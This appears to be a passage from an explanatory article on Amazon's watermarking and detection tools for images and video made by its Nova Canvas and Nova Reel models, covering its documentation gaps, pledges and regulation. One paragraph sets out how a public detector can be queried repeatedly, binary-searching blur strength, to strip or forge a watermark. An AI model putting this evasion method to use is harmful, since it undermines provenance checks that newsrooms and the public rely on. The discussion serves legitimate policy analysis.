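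To use the console version, a user opened "Watermark detection" in the Safeguards section, uploaded a JPG or PNG file of up to 18 MB and selected "Analyze". The console then displayed either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark NOT detected". The size limit was generous, since even an uncompressed Canvas image of the largest size, about 2,000 pixels on each side, takes up only about 12 MB. But many websites serve pictures as WebP files, which a user would first have to convert. The tool ran in only two AWS Regions, in Virginia and Oregon.

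Checking many files was harder for developers because the latest version of AWS's software development kit, the code library through which programs call AWS services, did not include the detection functions. AWS advised developers to set up a separate environment, uninstall the latest kit there and install a special version. AWS's *Actions*, the standard API reference, listed every Bedrock operation, and as of 1 May 2026 none detected watermarks. That fits the user guide, because AWS was distributing the preview separately.

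Amazon Science had also promised confidence scores. AWS did not mention any on the August 2026 page, and neither of the two console messages allows for a borderline result. AWS called the detection "highly accurate" without giving a detection rate or a false positive rate, and warned that results may be less accurate for modified images. A user with a cropped, compressed picture therefore could not have told from the console whether "NOT detected" was a borderline result or a clear negative.

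AWS's documentation was inconsistent about detecting watermarks in video. In the Service Card for Nova Reel, AWS wrote that "the detection solution" could check for the watermark and help customers confirm that a Nova model had made a video. But the only detector in the Bedrock guide accepted still images and covered Titan and Canvas. Someone could have uploaded a single frame as a PNG, since Amazon said the mark was in every frame, but a negative result would have meant little because AWS did not list Reel among the models the tool covered. AWS may have had a video detector that it used internally or shared with selected customers, but the guide did not explain how to use one.

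### A detector that was hard to find

Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a specialist's technical blog post written partly with a language model, says that neither the Bedrock user guide nor the API reference documents any way to run detection. It calls detection "a capability AWS asserts rather than one you can build on". The post is right about the API reference, but the user guide does give step-by-step instructions and names the two Regions.

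His mistake is easy to understand, because the instructions were on a page named after a different model, which a Nova customer had little reason to open. In the Canvas Service Card, AWS referred readers to a "launch blog" for more on watermark detection, and the link leads to the April 2024 post about Titan. As of 4 September 2026, *Responsible use*, a page in AWS's separate user guide for the Nova models, did not mention watermarks or a detector.

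Customers who followed the guide's change log would not have learned about the detector from it either. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* has no entry for Nova watermark detection up to 24 August 2026, although AWS logged the Titan version on 14 February 2024. The missing entry is weak evidence about when the feature arrived, because the log also has no entry for the launch of Nova Canvas or Nova Reel.

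### What a newsroom could do

When Amazon previewed Titan in 2023, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that AWS would later share tools to "empower any organization". If a local newspaper receives a picture of a collapsed bridge and wants to know whether Nova Canvas made it, an editor can upload the file to the Verify website. If the credentials are intact, they identify the model and the platform. If a social network has stripped the metadata, the editor needs an AWS account to check the image, and must find the right page of the Bedrock guide and use one of the two Regions.

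"Watermark detected" would then be strong evidence that an Amazon model was involved, though the message does not show whether it was Titan or Canvas. "Watermark NOT detected" would be much less conclusive. To rule out other companies' generators, the editor would have to repeat the check with each company's detector, where one exists.

The editor would have had fewer options with a video of the collapse. Verify could identify a Reel video only if the video was created with credentials and still had its metadata. For any other Reel video, the editor would have had to ask Amazon.

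The French AI company Mistral took a more open approach to checking than Amazon. In *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on 2 December 2026, it announced a detection API and a public verification page that people can use without going through a developer console. The comparison is not exact, because Mistral's watermark is for text, and for other files its tools read signed C2PA metadata. Mistral also leaves marking off by default for developers who use its API, whereas AWS said it marked everything Nova Canvas and Nova Reel produced.

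### The case for restricting access

A serious argument against making a watermark detector public is that attackers can use it to test their work. Suppose someone wants to remove the mark from a picture with as little blurring as possible and can choose among 256 strengths of blur. They upload the picture blurred at the middle strength. If the detector still finds the mark, they try a stronger blur, and if not, a weaker one. Each answer halves the range, so eight uploads are enough to find the weakest blur that works, provided that more blur never brings the mark back. A forger can similarly adjust a fake mark until the detector accepts it. Confidence scores make both tasks easier by showing whether each small change helped.

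This would justify requiring an account, limiting the number of uploads and perhaps withholding scores, but it does less to justify what AWS did. Anyone willing to open an AWS account could use the preview, and a determined attacker is more likely to do so than an editor checking a single picture before a deadline. Amazon did not offer this defence in its most detailed public answers on provenance, which it gave to the G7 in 2025. In those answers, it presented detection as something users already had.

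### After 30 September 2026

The retirement of both models did not affect the pictures and videos that customers had already made, which still contain whatever marks they had.

People can still check the credentials without any Nova system running. The main risks, as before, are that software strips the metadata and that old signatures stop validating.

The watermark is different because only Amazon can read it. If the company switches off its detector, the pattern will remain in the pixels, but nobody else will be able to check it. As of 12 October 2026, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's guide still included the pre-retirement instructions for checking Canvas images, but that doesn't show that the tool still worked. The example of Titan is somewhat reassuring. Its last version reached end of life on 30 June 2026, according to Barking Iguana, and AWS still documented detection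 of its marks two months later. But AWS described the detection API as "subject to change" and did not commit on that page to keeping it for any length of time.

The retirement also makes independent testing harder. Researchers need many marked images to measure how well a watermark survives editing, and they can no longer generate new ones with Nova Canvas. They would have to rely on images saved earlier, preferably as original files, because a copy from a social network may already be damaged.

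Customers can protect themselves by keeping their own records. Barking Iguana recommends storing the model's name and version, the request's ID, the prompt and a hash of the finished file each time a model generates an image. These records remain usable after the model is retired, and they work with any company's generator. But a compressed or cropped copy won't match the hash, and nobody can create the record afterwards. Private records also don't help a stranger who finds the image online.

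Newer products may not carry the marks. Barking Iguana reports that a team building an image feature on Bedrock today would use a model whose documentation describes no embedded provenance. The post does not discuss Nova 2 Omni, a later Amazon model that can also generate images, so it does not show whether that model's images carry marks.

### The pledge, clause by clause

Amazon made its fullest case in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* of November 2025. The Hiroshima process is a G7 initiative on advanced AI, and the OECD publishes companies' answers to the process's questionnaire. Amazon cited the watermarks in Reel and Canvas, the credentials in Canvas and Titan, and its seat on C2PA's steering committee, announced on 12 September 2024. It was also working to add credentials to AWS Elemental MediaConvert, a service that converts video files for broadcasters and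 streaming companies. News organisations could then sign the converted versions, and their distribution partners could check the footage before posting it.

In these answers, Amazon understated its record in one respect and overstated it in another. It omitted the credentials that AWS had added to Nova Reel five months earlier. It also wrote that "detection solutions" let users verify whether Nova models had generated content, naming Reel, Canvas and Sonic, which generates speech. Almost ten months later, the Bedrock guide documented detection only for Canvas. Asked in the questionnaire how users could identify AI-generated content, Amazon described the marks but did not explain how to use a detector.

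The table sets the main parts of the 2023 White House clause against this record.

| Part of the pledge | What Amazon delivered | What was missing | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust watermarking or provenance systems | Watermarks in both models; credentials in Canvas and later in Reel 1.1 | Published results on robustness | Yes, but "robust" is unproven |
| A mark that identifies the service or model | Credentials that name Amazon Nova and Bedrock | Credentials in earlier Reel videos, whose only mark was the watermark | Yes for Canvas, partly for Reel |
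| Tools or APIs to check whether content came from the company's system | A preview detector for Canvas images | A documented watermark detector for Reel | Partly |
| Work with industry and standards bodies on a shared framework | A seat on C2PA's steering committee and use of its format | Nothing significant | Yes |

The dispute is mainly about the tools. A defender of Amazon could argue that the pledge, read narrowly, required only a detector for customers and that the detector did not have to be a finished product. The preview would then satisfy the clause for Nova Canvas. The defender could also count Verify as a tool for Reel because it reads signed metadata that Amazon supplied, even though Amazon did not build Verify.

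Even this generous reading leaves a gap, because many Reel videos never had credentials, and Amazon documented no tool that anyone, including the customer who made such a video, could use to confirm that it came from Reel. Amazon could still argue that the pledge's limited scope excluded Reel, but it did not do so in its G7 answers, where it presented Reel's watermark as part of its provenance work.

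Critics can reasonably judge Amazon by the clause's stated aim of helping users, even though the wording requires less. A preview inside a cloud console, with instructions on another model's page, did little to help users. By that standard, Amazon kept the part of the clause about marking much better than the part about checking.

### Binding rules

Binding rules came too late to make much difference to Nova Canvas and Nova Reel, covering at most the models' last eight weeks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images and video in a machine-readable way and make them detectable. AWS offered both models from its data centres in Ireland. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Any extension past September 2026 would have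 let both models retire before the duty applied to them. AWS lists a "publicly accessible detection solution" among the minimum obligations in the finalised code on marking, which is a stricter standard than a preview in the Bedrock console. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool, and a 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026 as well.
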